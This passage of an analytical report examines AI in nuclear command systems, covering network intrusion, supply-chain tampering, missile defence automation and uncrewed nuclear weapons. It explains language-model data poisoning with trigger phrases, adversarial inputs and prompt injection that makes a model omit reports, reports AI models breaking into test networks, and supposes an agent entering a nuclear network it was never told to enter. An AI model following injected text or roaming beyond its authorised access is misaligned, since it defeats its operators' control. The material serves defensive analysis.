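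Defenders of the films can reply that the crude fear has been useful, because no politician now wants to defend machine launch. A frightening story may well do more to build a consensus against it than a paper on sensor errors. Shanahan sees such a consensus growing internationally, and cites the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping.

But commanders had their own reasons for keeping humans in the loop. General Hartinger, who ran NORAD, met the screenwriters of *WarGames* during their research. Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, recalls him complaining that the Pentagon was always pressing him to take humans out of the loop to speed things up. Hartinger loved the film's message because he already agreed with it. In Moscow, Surikov's account of why Marshal Akhromeyev rejected the fully automatic trigger does not involve films.

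Direct evidence for either claim is scarce. Minutes in which an official rejected an automatic system and cited a film would support the defenders. The critics would need to show that officials neglected the danger of false information because they were worried about a rebellious computer. Cotton's remarks show only that he expected his audience to have *WarGames* in mind. The history of NSDD-145 counts somewhat against the critics. According to Kaplan, after Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a computer tries to start a war, he asked whether an outsider could break into the military's computers. Such a break-in is one way that false information could reach a commander.

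## Protecting the system from intrusion and deception

An adversary might attack a nuclear command system to block warnings or launch orders, or to mislead officers into seeing an attack that isn't happening or missing a real one. Deliberate deception is harder to guard against than accidental false alarms. In June 1980, officers could check the false missile counts on their screens against the sensor feeds, but an attacker would try to corrupt both. Two sensors with independent faults give strong protection against accidents, but an attacker can choose when they fail and target anything they share.

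A state planning a first strike would want to hide its missiles or block its target's order to retaliate. It would have little reason to fake an attack, because the target might fire back. A fake attack would make more sense for a third party that wanted two other states to fight, or for an attacker that wanted to discredit the warning system so that officers ignored the next alarm.

### Intrusion and compromised suppliers

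The basic defence against intruders is to keep the network off the internet. Old equipment helped, including the eight-inch floppy disks that the US Air Force used until 2019 in a system that carries launch messages. The United States is now replacing such equipment with digital technology. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) puts the cost at more than $77 billion.

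Isolation is rarely complete, because someone has to bring in updates and spare parts. In 2008 a worm on a flash drive got into classified American military networks. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid code in an update to network-management software made by SolarWinds. Thousands of organisations installed it, including the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, though the Department of Energy said the intruders had reached only business networks. The code was added before SolarWinds signed the update, so the digital signature was valid, and checking it confirmed the sender without revealing the tampering.

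Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the 2023 study, considers weapons components the most dangerous target. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), she writes that tampering with parts such as computer chips is extremely difficult and would take years. But a state with hidden access to many of an enemy's weapons might believe it could strike first without facing retaliation. The main protection is to use different hardware and software in bombers, submarines and silos, so that an attacker needs a separate way into each.

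AI could reduce that diversity. If a military buys one language model and adapts it for several command posts, they will all depend on the same supplier and may share the same flaw. Tampering is also harder to find in a large model than in ordinary code, which engineers can read.

### What the 2026 tests imply

AI also makes intrusion cheaper. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated networks without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had compromised AISI's hardest network in every run they completed, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and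 GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target as a business network that had passed a security design review, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

The result matters for the contractors, software suppliers and maintenance offices around nuclear command, because they run networks much like the simulated one. It is much weaker evidence about an isolated military network. Nobody was defending the simulated network during the test, a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit such use. To attack an isolated system, a model would first need a person or a supplier to carry it inside. It would then have to work on unusual equipment, understand a secret design and perhaps stay hidden for years.

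Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found limits. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. These limits may not last, since AISI's tests went from a weakly defended network to its hardest one in about eight months.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that none exploited a new kind of weakness. Models from four companies also reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

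Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before an enemy does. But Dave Chismon, an NCSC official quoted in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), warns that defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. Nuclear command is an extreme case, because a defensive program that can cut suspicious connections might cut the one carrying a launch order.

### Corrupted data and false signals

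Machine learning gives attackers ways to deceive a system without breaking into it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples that teach a model a hidden rule, such as ignoring any track with a particular feature. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the rule, because the model behaves normally until the feature appears.

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to insert a hidden rule into language models of very different sizes. The rule only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and subtler behaviour may be harder to plant. An attacker would have to get into closed military records to tamper with a missile classifier's training data, but a language model that summarises intelligence has usually learned from the open internet, where anyone can publish.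 Developers can guard the training data, record where it came from, and compare the model's answers with those of another model trained on separate data.

Attackers can also craft an input that a trained model misclassifies, without tampering with its training. Suppose, as a much simplified example, that a classifier scores an image by adding 5,000 readings that suggest a missile and subtracting 5,000 that suggest there isn't one. If random noise shifts each reading up or down by 0.01, the shifts mostly cancel out and the score changes by about 1. If an attacker shifts each reading by the same amount but always in the direction that pushes the score the way they want, the score changes by 100. A person looking at the image might see no difference, and a developer who had tested the classifier only with random noise would think it was robust.

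Fooling a warning satellite's classifier would be much harder than fooling one that labels photographs. An attacker cannot adjust individual sensor readings or practise on a classified model, and a rocket has to burn fuel, so it will still produce a plume. The attacker would also have to fool radar, which detects missiles on a different principle. Running a simple rule-based detector alongside the model would add another obstacle.

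Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which they may treat text in a document as an instruction. For example, a web page or an intercepted message could tell the model to leave certain reports out of its summary. The Federation of American Scientists lists this among the ways that AI gives attackers more targets in NC3. It recommends simulated attacks on both the software and the people using it, and tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

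False sensor signals are much older than machine learning. An attacker can release decoys that look like warheads on radar, or transmit invented data to a ground station. If a satellite attaches to its data a code that only it can produce, the ground station can reject invented data. The code does not help against decoys, because it proves only that the data came from the satellite. AI might help an attacker forge consistent signals across several channels. It can also help defenders by comparing many sensors and finding the one whose readings differ from the rest.

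For this reason, Schneider thinks faking data from a few sensors would achieve little. She worries more about the centres that combine the data. If operators discovered that someone had altered information there, they might distrust everything on their screens, including a correct report that no attack was under way. She considers this kind of attack both more likely and more dangerous than one that shuts a centre down.

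Officers need a manual fallback, such as direct sensor feeds, telephones and paper procedures. In October 2010 a badly fitted circuit card cut normal communications with 50 American land-based missiles for most of an hour, though an airborne command post could still have launched them. An intrusion might have looked much the same at first. Fallbacks work only if crews practise them. They are also slow, which makes them hard to combine with a policy of launching on warning.

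### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

The danger of these weaknesses depends partly on what leaders do when they learn of them. Schneider and colleagues ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

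The researchers told some teams, chosen at random, that they had a way to hack the neighbour's NC3 and cut off its ability to launch. Some teams learned that the neighbour could do the same to them. The researchers described the hack almost identically in both cases, as one that would probably work, though nobody knew for how long.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
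|---|---|---|
| It can hack the neighbour and is safe itself | 41% | 21% |
| Each side can hack the other | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour can hack | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side can hack | 28% | 0% |

Many theorists had expected vulnerable teams to fire early, before they lost the ability to. None of the teams facing only a vulnerability did so, and many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious. The ability to hack the enemy was more dangerous because it encouraged teams to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned such attacks. Of these, 39 planned to use hacking, and 19 of those 39 also planned to use other means, such as air strikes. More than 30% of the teams without a hacking tool included one in their plans anyway.

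To make sure that a hacker could not stop them from retaliating, some teams gave launch authority to lower commanders or to machines, which also made an accidental launch more likely. One team delegated authority with orders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3 alone. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site could launch on its own authority if the country came under nuclear attack or lost the war. The study does not include the number of teams that chose automation.

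The percentages represent few teams. If the four groups were about the same size, 21% was about six teams and 11% about three, so the gap between those two groups could easily be chance. Chance is less likely to explain why all nine or so teams that used nuclear weapons had the hacking tool, since that would be about as improbable as nine coin tosses all landing the same way.

The hacking tool was also deliberately unrealistic. The researchers say a tool that effective is unlikely unless the target's NC3 is highly centralised. No opponent responded to the teams' moves, and only 16% of players described themselves as nuclear experts. The game is better evidence of how people reason about such a tool than of how often they would use one.

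Secrecy adds to the danger. Gartzke and Lindsay, whose work Schneider and colleagues draw on, point out that a hacking tool may stop working at any time, so its owner has a reason to use it early. The owner also can't threaten the victim with it, because the victim would then fix the flaw. The victim may therefore stand firm in a crisis, believing that its missiles work, while the attacker is confident that they don't. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* likewise warns that states would have rational reasons to misrepresent the balance of power.

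AI tools could increase this overconfidence. A president who has heard that a model broke into the hardest test network every time might believe an adviser who promises the same success against an enemy's launch system, even though nobody could have tested the model there. Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading networks over more nodes and connections, partly to make attackers doubt that a hack would work.

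### Entanglement

States can also threaten an enemy's nuclear command without meaning to. In a 2018 article that Schneider quotes, nuclear security specialist James Acton argued that in a conventional war between the United States and Russia or China, both sides would have strong reasons to attack satellites and networks that serve conventional forces. Many of these also serve nuclear forces, so the attacks could badly damage one or both sides' nuclear command.

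American infrared satellites watch for nuclear attack but can also detect conventional missiles and help interceptors find them. An enemy firing conventional missiles at American bases would benefit from blinding the satellites, but officials in Washington might take their loss for the start of a nuclear attack. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its warning and command systems.

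An intruder who can copy data from a network can often damage it later, so officials who find an intrusion may be unable to tell whether its purpose was espionage or sabotage. The intruder might only want reassurance that no attack is coming. An AI agent that explores networks by itself could make this worse by entering a nuclear system that its controllers never told it to enter.

Joint command networks could deepen the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces. The American plan includes integrating NC3 and relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Such analysis works best when the data is in one place, which favours a few large data centres serving both forces. Schneider warns that these would be tempting targets even in a limited conventional war. The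 entanglement can also include private companies. Pathfinder, a NORAD program described by Mishra and Reiner, uses both commercial and military sensors, so an attack on a company could affect what NORAD sees.

Separate networks would remove much of the ambiguity, but Schneider argues that an attacker who wanted to disable nuclear forces would then know exactly what to hit, especially if everything passed through a few hubs. She expects separate networks with many small nodes to be the most resilient, though also the least efficient and most expensive. She derives this from network theory and has not tested it.

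Sharing might protect a system, because attackers have a reason to hold back when civilian and security systems depend on each other, an idea for which Schneider cites Jon Lindsay and Joseph Nye. An enemy that knows a satellite carries nuclear warnings may leave it alone for fear of the response. This argument is more convincing for missiles than for hacking, because the loss of a satellite is obvious, whereas hackers may expect to stay hidden. In the wargame, players often chose hacking because it seemed covert and less likely to escalate the crisis. Their own vulnerability restrained some teams in the first scenario, but in the second, 92% of the teams that could both hack and be hacked chose to hack.

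### Hoaxes, fake media and public alarm

Deception can also bypass the command system and reach leaders directly. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* later reported that Pakistan had put its air force on high alert. India said its minister had made no such call. Voice-cloning software would now make a similar hoax more convincing.

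In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which an Israeli defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The fake was crude and needed no AI, and the man it named as minister had already left office. It still fooled Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, whose post gave him a seat on the country's National Command Authority. He replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry answered that the quotation was false, and the dispute went no further.

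The Hawaii alert of 13 January 2018 alarmed far more people but had less effect on those in command. During an unannounced drill, a worker at the state's emergency agency mistook a recorded message for a real warning and sent an alert to phones across the islands, saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to correct the alert, but military commanders had used their own sensors to confirm within a few minutes that there was no missile. A foreign government that saw Americans rushing for shelter might still have suspected that the United States was about to attack and was preparing for retaliation.

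During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fabricated video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and some Indian media repeated the claim. Several Indian channels also falsely reported an attack on Karachi's port. A forged bulletin about a radiation leak later circulated alongside rumours that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear site, until the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no leak.

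At least one fake from the conflict reached a senior official. Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, cited a fabricated front page when he told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had called Pakistan's air force the king of the skies. Dar, too, had a seat on the National Command Authority. He used the fake to boast, not to make a military decision. There is no public evidence that fabricated material influenced either side's nuclear decisions, though governments would have reason to keep quiet if it had.

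India and Pakistan could check for themselves whether a port or a nuclear site had been hit. They would find it harder to check what the other side's leaders had said in private or what they intended, which were the subjects of the 2008 and 2016 hoaxes. Fake reports of enemy atrocities could also create public pressure for a quick response, even if leaders doubted them. A call on an established hotline could expose a false threat within minutes, but each side would need a way to confirm that the voice was genuine.

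## Missile defence and uncrewed nuclear weapons

Missile defence crews may have only seconds to try to shoot down an incoming missile, while leaders may have a few minutes to check a threatening call over a hotline. Because they have so little time, these crews have automated more of their work than anyone else in the nuclear field.

Once a missile defence system has used sensor data to pick out a warhead and predict its path, it has to choose an interceptor, get permission to fire, steer the interceptor into the warhead and check whether it hit. People mainly give the permission, and computers do almost everything else because the interceptor and warhead approach each other at several kilometres a second.

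The time officers have to approve an intercept depends on the missile's phase of flight. A long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, its warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes, and the final dive through the atmosphere takes less than a minute. American interceptors in Alaska and California aim for warheads as they coast, which leaves officers time to approve a shot. Closer to the target there may be no time, so Patriot crews can choose the automatic mode and only supervise. Once its crew has switched it to automatic, the Phalanx gun on many warships finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, at such close range that a sailor has little chance to intervene.

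Interceptors in orbit would have to hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released warheads and decoys. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates the cost of a defence that includes them. Engaging ten missiles launched at almost the same time would take 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). To reach a missile in time, the satellites would have to orbit so low that air resistance would limit their lives to about five years.

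A rough calculation shows how much larger and more expensive human approval would make such a system. Suppose that a missile burns for four minutes, detection and tracking take 45 seconds, and an interceptor averages 5 kilometres a second. The interceptor can then reach a missile 975 kilometres away while it is still burning. If an officer takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, that distance falls to 825 kilometres. The area each satellite covers is proportional to the square of the distance, so the defence needs about 40% more satellites. On the budget office's figures, that means about 3,100 extra satellites and an additional $68 billion, excluding replacements.

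### When a mistaken interception matters

A mistaken interception usually does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. American interceptors for long-range missiles carry no warhead and destroy their target by colliding with it. Firing one in response to a false alarm wastes an expensive rocket and leaves one fewer for a real attack.

Patriot crews mistakenly killed three allied airmen in 2003, but some mistakes in missile defence would be much worse. Analysts believe that the interceptors around Moscow carry nuclear warheads, so a false alarm there could end in a nuclear explosion over Russia's own territory. An interceptor fired from Alaska at a North Korean missile would fly in Russia's general direction on a rocket about as large as an intercontinental missile, and a Russian radar crew would have to work out whether it was an attack.

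Interceptors in orbit might also attack a satellite launch by mistake. More than 250 rockets a year now head for orbit. If an automatic defence wrongly attacked one in a thousand, it would destroy one about every four years, quite possibly over the country that launched it and perhaps with astronauts on board. Launch notices would prevent most such errors, but a notice can fail to reach the people who need it, as Norway's did in 1995.

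### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome is the American plan for a national missile defence. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for protection against every kind of missile attack by any adversary. But in September 2026 the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, said he wanted to defend first against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack" (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). A first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing sensors and interceptors, and a second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

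Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20. Most of the gap probably comes from pricing different systems. The budget office priced what the executive order asked for, because the Pentagon refused to brief it on the actual design. Orbital interceptors make up 60% of the budget office's total, and without them the figure falls to $448 billion, as Defense One (2026) reported. That is about $22 billion a year, not far from Guetlein's $18.5 billion. Guetlein has said he will not produce orbital boost-phase interceptors unless they are affordable and can be built in large numbers, according to Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome czar signals space-based interceptors not guaranteed, as DoD weighs cost* (2026). Twelve companies have passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

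Funding for Golden Dome may run out before its technical problems are solved. The administration asked for about $17.5 billion for the 2027 fiscal year but put only $398 million of it in the ordinary budget. The rest depended on a separate party-line bill, which the Senate's Republican leader indicated in September was unlikely to pass. Senate appropriators then cut the request heavily in their draft bill, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. The White House has asked Congress to allow $5 billion more under a temporary spending measure, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026).

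The command software is further along than the new weapons. *Written Statement ASD Berkowitz*, an official statement to Congress, describes a system with "artificial intelligence-enabled battle management". General Gregory Guillot, who leads US Northern Command, wants it to replace a dozen or more separate command systems with one screen that follows a missile from launch to impact. Nine companies are building it. After a live demonstration, Guetlein called their network "comparable" to the existing ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. At that point, it did not yet improve on them. Larger tests followed in the summer.

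Officials have published little about what the AI would do. Slides from a 2025 meeting with contractors mention an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" without explaining it, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). At a conference that week, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton suggested that software could recommend interceptions while people moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and that two people could then do the work of a dozen. Lockheed Martin (2026) has demonstrated a similar prototype for the defence of Guam, though only in a simulation. It combines data from several weapon systems and recommends which shots to take. Sherman's *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (2025) reports that Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, argues that the timelines require battle management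 without any human input.

Guetlein's position lies between these. He said in September 2026 that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more and more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who work in the industry and support the programme, object in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that this leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an adversary learns what triggers the change. They want the government to write the rules in advance and rehearse them. Their model is Israel's civil defence command, which automatically sends out warnings within seconds of a radar detection. Automation works there partly because a false warning only sends people to shelters, whereas a false interception could destroy another country's rocket.

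The choice of when to automate also depends on the warning system. A false report of a mass attack, like the one on American screens in November 1979, is the kind of report that would lead a commander to hand control to the software. The software would then have the least supervision when its data was wrong. Requiring confirmation from two kinds of sensor before anyone changes the mode would help, but it would use up most of the time available for hitting missiles as they rise. The budget office's design raises a related problem, because each layer of interceptors could keep working if it lost contact with national command, which is predelegation for defensive weapons.

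### Why a shield can make an adversary fire sooner

Critics of missile defence worry less about its errors than about its success. Imagine a country with 300 warheads facing an enemy whose defences can stop 25. If the enemy strikes first and destroys 90% of them, the defences have to deal only with what is left:

| What the country does | Warheads launched | Stopped | Warheads that land |
|---|---|---|---|
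| Launches all 300 before the enemy's warheads arrive | 300 | 25 | 275 |
| Retaliates after losing 90% | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Builds up to 550, then retaliates after losing 90% | 55 | 25 | 30 |

The defence barely affects a full attack but nearly eliminates the retaliation that deterrence depends on. The country could restore its second strike by building 250 more warheads, ten for every one the defence can stop. Launching on warning would be much cheaper and quicker, but a false alarm could start a war.

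Supporters of missile defence reply that no planned system could stop a large strike. Even the trillion-dollar version would probably fail against an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026). However, the adversary fears that the system could stop the weapons it would have left after a first strike. The reply is convincing for Russia, whose submarines and mobile launchers would leave it far more than 25 warheads. It is less convincing for China, which has a smaller force, and hardly applies to North Korea, whose missiles the defence is supposed to stop.

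Limited missile defences may relieve the pressure to retaliate at once. A president warned of one or two incoming missiles could rely on interceptors and wait to find out who had fired the missiles. Protecting leaders and command posts would also ease the fear that a launch order must be given immediately or never. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, followed a similar logic in banning nationwide defences but allowing small ones around a capital or a missile field.

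Golden Dome's first stage fits this argument quite well, but the president would need to trust interceptors that have had few realistic tests. Russian and Chinese planners must also prepare for the 2035 stage. Its design is secret, so they are likely to assume the worst. In May 2025 their governments jointly called the project "deeply destabilizing". New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House (2026) notes, so neither country has a legal ceiling on how many warheads it deploys in response.

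### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Russia has presented two uncrewed weapons, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the very large Poseidon torpedo, as its answer to American missile defences. When Vladimir Putin unveiled them in March 2018, he blamed the American withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Both weapons use a small nuclear reactor for propulsion, so fuel hardly limits their range, and neither follows the ballistic arc that missile defences are designed to detect.

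On 26 October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October. Norwegian intelligence confirmed a launch from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. On 29 October Putin announced that a submarine had released a Poseidon the day before and that the Poseidon's reactor had run for some time, but he gave no distance. The announcements show progress after earlier setbacks. In 2019 at least five Russian specialists died in an explosion that American officials linked to the recovery of a Burevestnik from the sea.

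Putin's explanation for the weapons is only partly convincing. The United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, while Russia had more than 1,500 deployed strategic warheads and could already overwhelm them. Poseidon and Burevestnik make more sense as insurance against much better defences in the future, or as a show of strength. Burevestnik's average speed in the announced test was about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner, so a fighter could shoot it down if it were detected.

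Once in flight, these weapons raise different problems from a ballistic missile:

| Weapon | Time to reach a distant target | Navigation | Contact after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | About 30 minutes | Largely fixed once the engines stop | No recall |
| Burevestnik | Many hours | Steers itself throughout | Radio is possible; Russia has not described any recall |
| Poseidon | About two days for 5,000 kilometres, at an estimated 100 kilometres an hour | Steers itself underwater, without satellite signals | Very difficult at depth |
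| Crewed bomber | About eight hours | Crew | Radio, and the crew can turn back |

A Poseidon torpedo, like a ballistic missile, cannot be recalled after launch. The war is unlikely to change much during a missile's half-hour flight, but a Poseidon could take two days to arrive. In that time, governments could agree to a ceasefire or learn that the attack they were answering never happened. Sending new orders to the torpedo would be difficult because radio waves penetrate seawater poorly. Sound travels much further but carries little data, and an enemy might hear it. A torpedo that came near the surface to listen for orders would be easier to find.

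The designers therefore face the "always and never" dilemma after launch as well as before it. An enemy who steals the recall code can turn the weapon back, but if the weapon doesn't accept a recall signal, its own government can't stop it. Someone also has to decide in advance whether a weapon that loses contact continues its attack or aborts it, and Russia has not said which it chose.

Steering does not require advanced AI. A torpedo can use fixed rules to estimate its position from its own movements and correct the estimate by comparing the seabed with a stored map. There is no public evidence that either weapon chooses its own target. A navigation error could still leave a reactor and a nuclear warhead on a neutral country's coast.

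Both weapons are too slow for a surprise attack on an enemy's missiles, so they are mainly useful for retaliation. In deterrence theory, they should reassure Moscow that it can wait before retaliating, as Perimeter was supposed to, but Russia's submarines already provide most of that reassurance. Poseidon would also produce no rocket plume for warning satellites to detect, so the first sign of an attack might be an explosion in a harbour, with no track to show who was responsible.

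### North Korea's underwater drone

North Korea announced a similar but much smaller weapon, Haeil, in March 2023. State media reported that it had cruised underwater for more than 59 hours before exploding a test warhead, and that it was meant to cause a "radioactive tsunami" near enemy ships and ports. South Korea's military thought these claims were probably exaggerated or fabricated. A second version supposedly covered 1,000 kilometres in 71 hours, or about 14 kilometres an hour.

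Even if it worked, the Haeil underwater drone would add little to North Korea's ballistic missiles, which are faster and harder to stop. Because the drones are slow, North Korea would have to send them out early in a crisis to avoid losing them in port, before its leaders knew whether they wanted a nuclear war. It might then be unable to call them back.

### Crews on nuclear bombers

The United States faces a milder version of this problem with the B-21, its new bomber. The Air Force designed the aircraft so that it could one day fly without a crew, but plans to fly it with one. General Robin Rand, who then commanded the bomber force, told Congress in 2016 that he particularly wanted a person on board for nuclear missions.

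The crew may not matter much for an ordinary recall. A programmer could easily give an uncrewed aircraft the Cold War rule of turning back unless a "go" message arrives. People are more useful in situations that no rule covers, such as contradictory orders or a damaged aircraft that has to land somewhere with nuclear weapons on board. Removing the crew could also make leaders less careful. A president might send an uncrewed bomber closer to a border because no American would be at risk, and an opponent might shoot it down for the same reason.

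An uncrewed aircraft can also end up in an adversary's possession. In December 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down almost intact in Iran. Iran said it had taken control of the drone, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Either explanation would be alarming if the aircraft had been carrying a nuclear bomb.

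## What each nuclear-armed state is building

The United States plans to keep people aboard its nuclear bombers, but it is replacing much of the equipment that would carry orders to them. Other nuclear-armed states are also rebuilding their warning and command systems, and most publish far less. Outsiders have to work from official statements and the few purchases and tests that become public, and guess the rest. Those guesses can easily exaggerate the role of AI. Most of the AI described in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) is in missiles, aircraft, drones and factories, and much less is in systems that would inform or carry a launch order.

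### The American replacement programme

The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that sustaining and modernising American NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. The main programmes replace satellites and aircraft:

| Task | Present system | Replacement | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting missile launches | Space-Based Infrared System | A new generation of infrared satellites, then a larger number in lower orbits | In development |
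| Sending orders during a nuclear war | Hardened satellites that took over fully in 2025 | Evolved Strategic SATCOM satellites | In development |
| Airborne command post for the president | E-4B | E-4C | Testing began in 2025 |
| Relaying orders to submarines | E-6B | E-130J | In development |
| Launching land-based missiles from the air | E-6B | Not yet chosen | In November 2025 the Pentagon made the Air Force responsible for the replacement, which is in early planning; the Navy still flies the mission |

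The number of US NC3 systems is uncertain. Gebara (2026) told Congress in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* that there are more than 150, and that the Air Force and Space Force manage about three-quarters of them. That is consistent with Shanahan's figure of more than 100 for the Air Force. The higher estimate of 250 probably counts some components separately.

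The old equipment has to last until its replacements arrive. According to *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), the Air Force is so short of parts for its four E-4Bs that it is taking unused ones from a retired NASA airliner. The Space Force has already retired the last two warning satellites of a 1970s design (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*) but has yet to field the newest generation, so the Space-Based Infrared System covers the gap. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads STRATCOM, calls the replacement effort "once-in-every-other-generation" because the Pentagon is replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers at the same time (Salem, *STRATCOM*).

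None of the programmes in the table is an AI project, but they affect how much AI the military could add later. Hays points out that many NC3 components were built with analogue technology and are only now being converted to digital. An AI system can't learn from data that isn't recorded digitally, so a delay to a new satellite or radio terminal may also delay the use of AI.

### What American officers want from AI

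In an October 2024 speech published by STRATCOM, General Cotton said his command was developing "human-led decision support tools" with AI. His written testimony the following March, which Hays quotes, was more cautious. He asked for data scientists and more computing platforms, and described a gap to bridge before nuclear systems could adopt machine learning.

At an intelligence conference in Tampa in August 2026, Correll warned that controlling information may become as important as controlling territory, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). GovCIO Media & Research reports that he said the first country to make full, responsible use of AI in sensing, planning and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He wanted software that quickly models missions and runs war games, and said AI would not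 replace people in key decisions. But he said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use, because programmes often fail to mature and agencies keep their data to themselves. In almost two years, STRATCOM had publicly described little beyond tools still in development.

The better-documented uses are more modest. Davis, who commands the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, says his command is using machine learning to detect intrusions and attempts to overload its networks. It is also merging several older mission-planning programs into one, though he does not describe the result as AI. In August 2026 the Air Force was looking for a single AI interface to Minuteman III maintenance data now held in 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*. If such an interface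 gave a wrong answer, technicians might replace the wrong part. Software to identify missile threats would come closer to nuclear warning, but the Pentagon was only asking companies for proposals that September, according to Peck.

Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command suggested a bolder use at a 2025 symposium covered by The War Zone. He wanted AI to choose the fastest and safest path for a message from the president to the forces. He said a human operator could not do this with signals going in a hundred directions and some channels compromised. The need is less obvious for a launch order, which is reportedly only about 150 characters long. A command post could send such a short message over every surviving channel at once and rely on the authentication codes to expose forgeries. Choosing a path matters more for conference calls and large files, which use much more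 of a damaged network's capacity.

Neuman also said that a human must stay in the loop because nobody could tell from an AI system's output whether its data was corrupt. To detect the corruption, that human would need a second source of data.

AI might also reach nuclear command without anyone deciding to put it there. The Pentagon wants to link the sensors and weapons of all its services in a single network, a plan called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Hays writes that NC3 modernisation must fit in with this plan, and worries that nuclear safety could lose priority as a result. Cotton presented the connection as an advantage, saying that superiority in AI "allows for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities" (*New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025). If conventional and nuclear forces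 share a network, a program that a conventional command bought to sort sensor reports could end up sorting the reports that nuclear commanders see. Responsibility for NC3 is still divided among several organisations, so it isn't clear who would notice if this happened.

### Russia

Russian officials have said little about AI in nuclear command. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles, have announced plans to use AI in robots that guard missile bases, according to Russian state media. These robots could kill a sentry by mistake, but they could not launch a missile. Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, but he was talking about technology in general.

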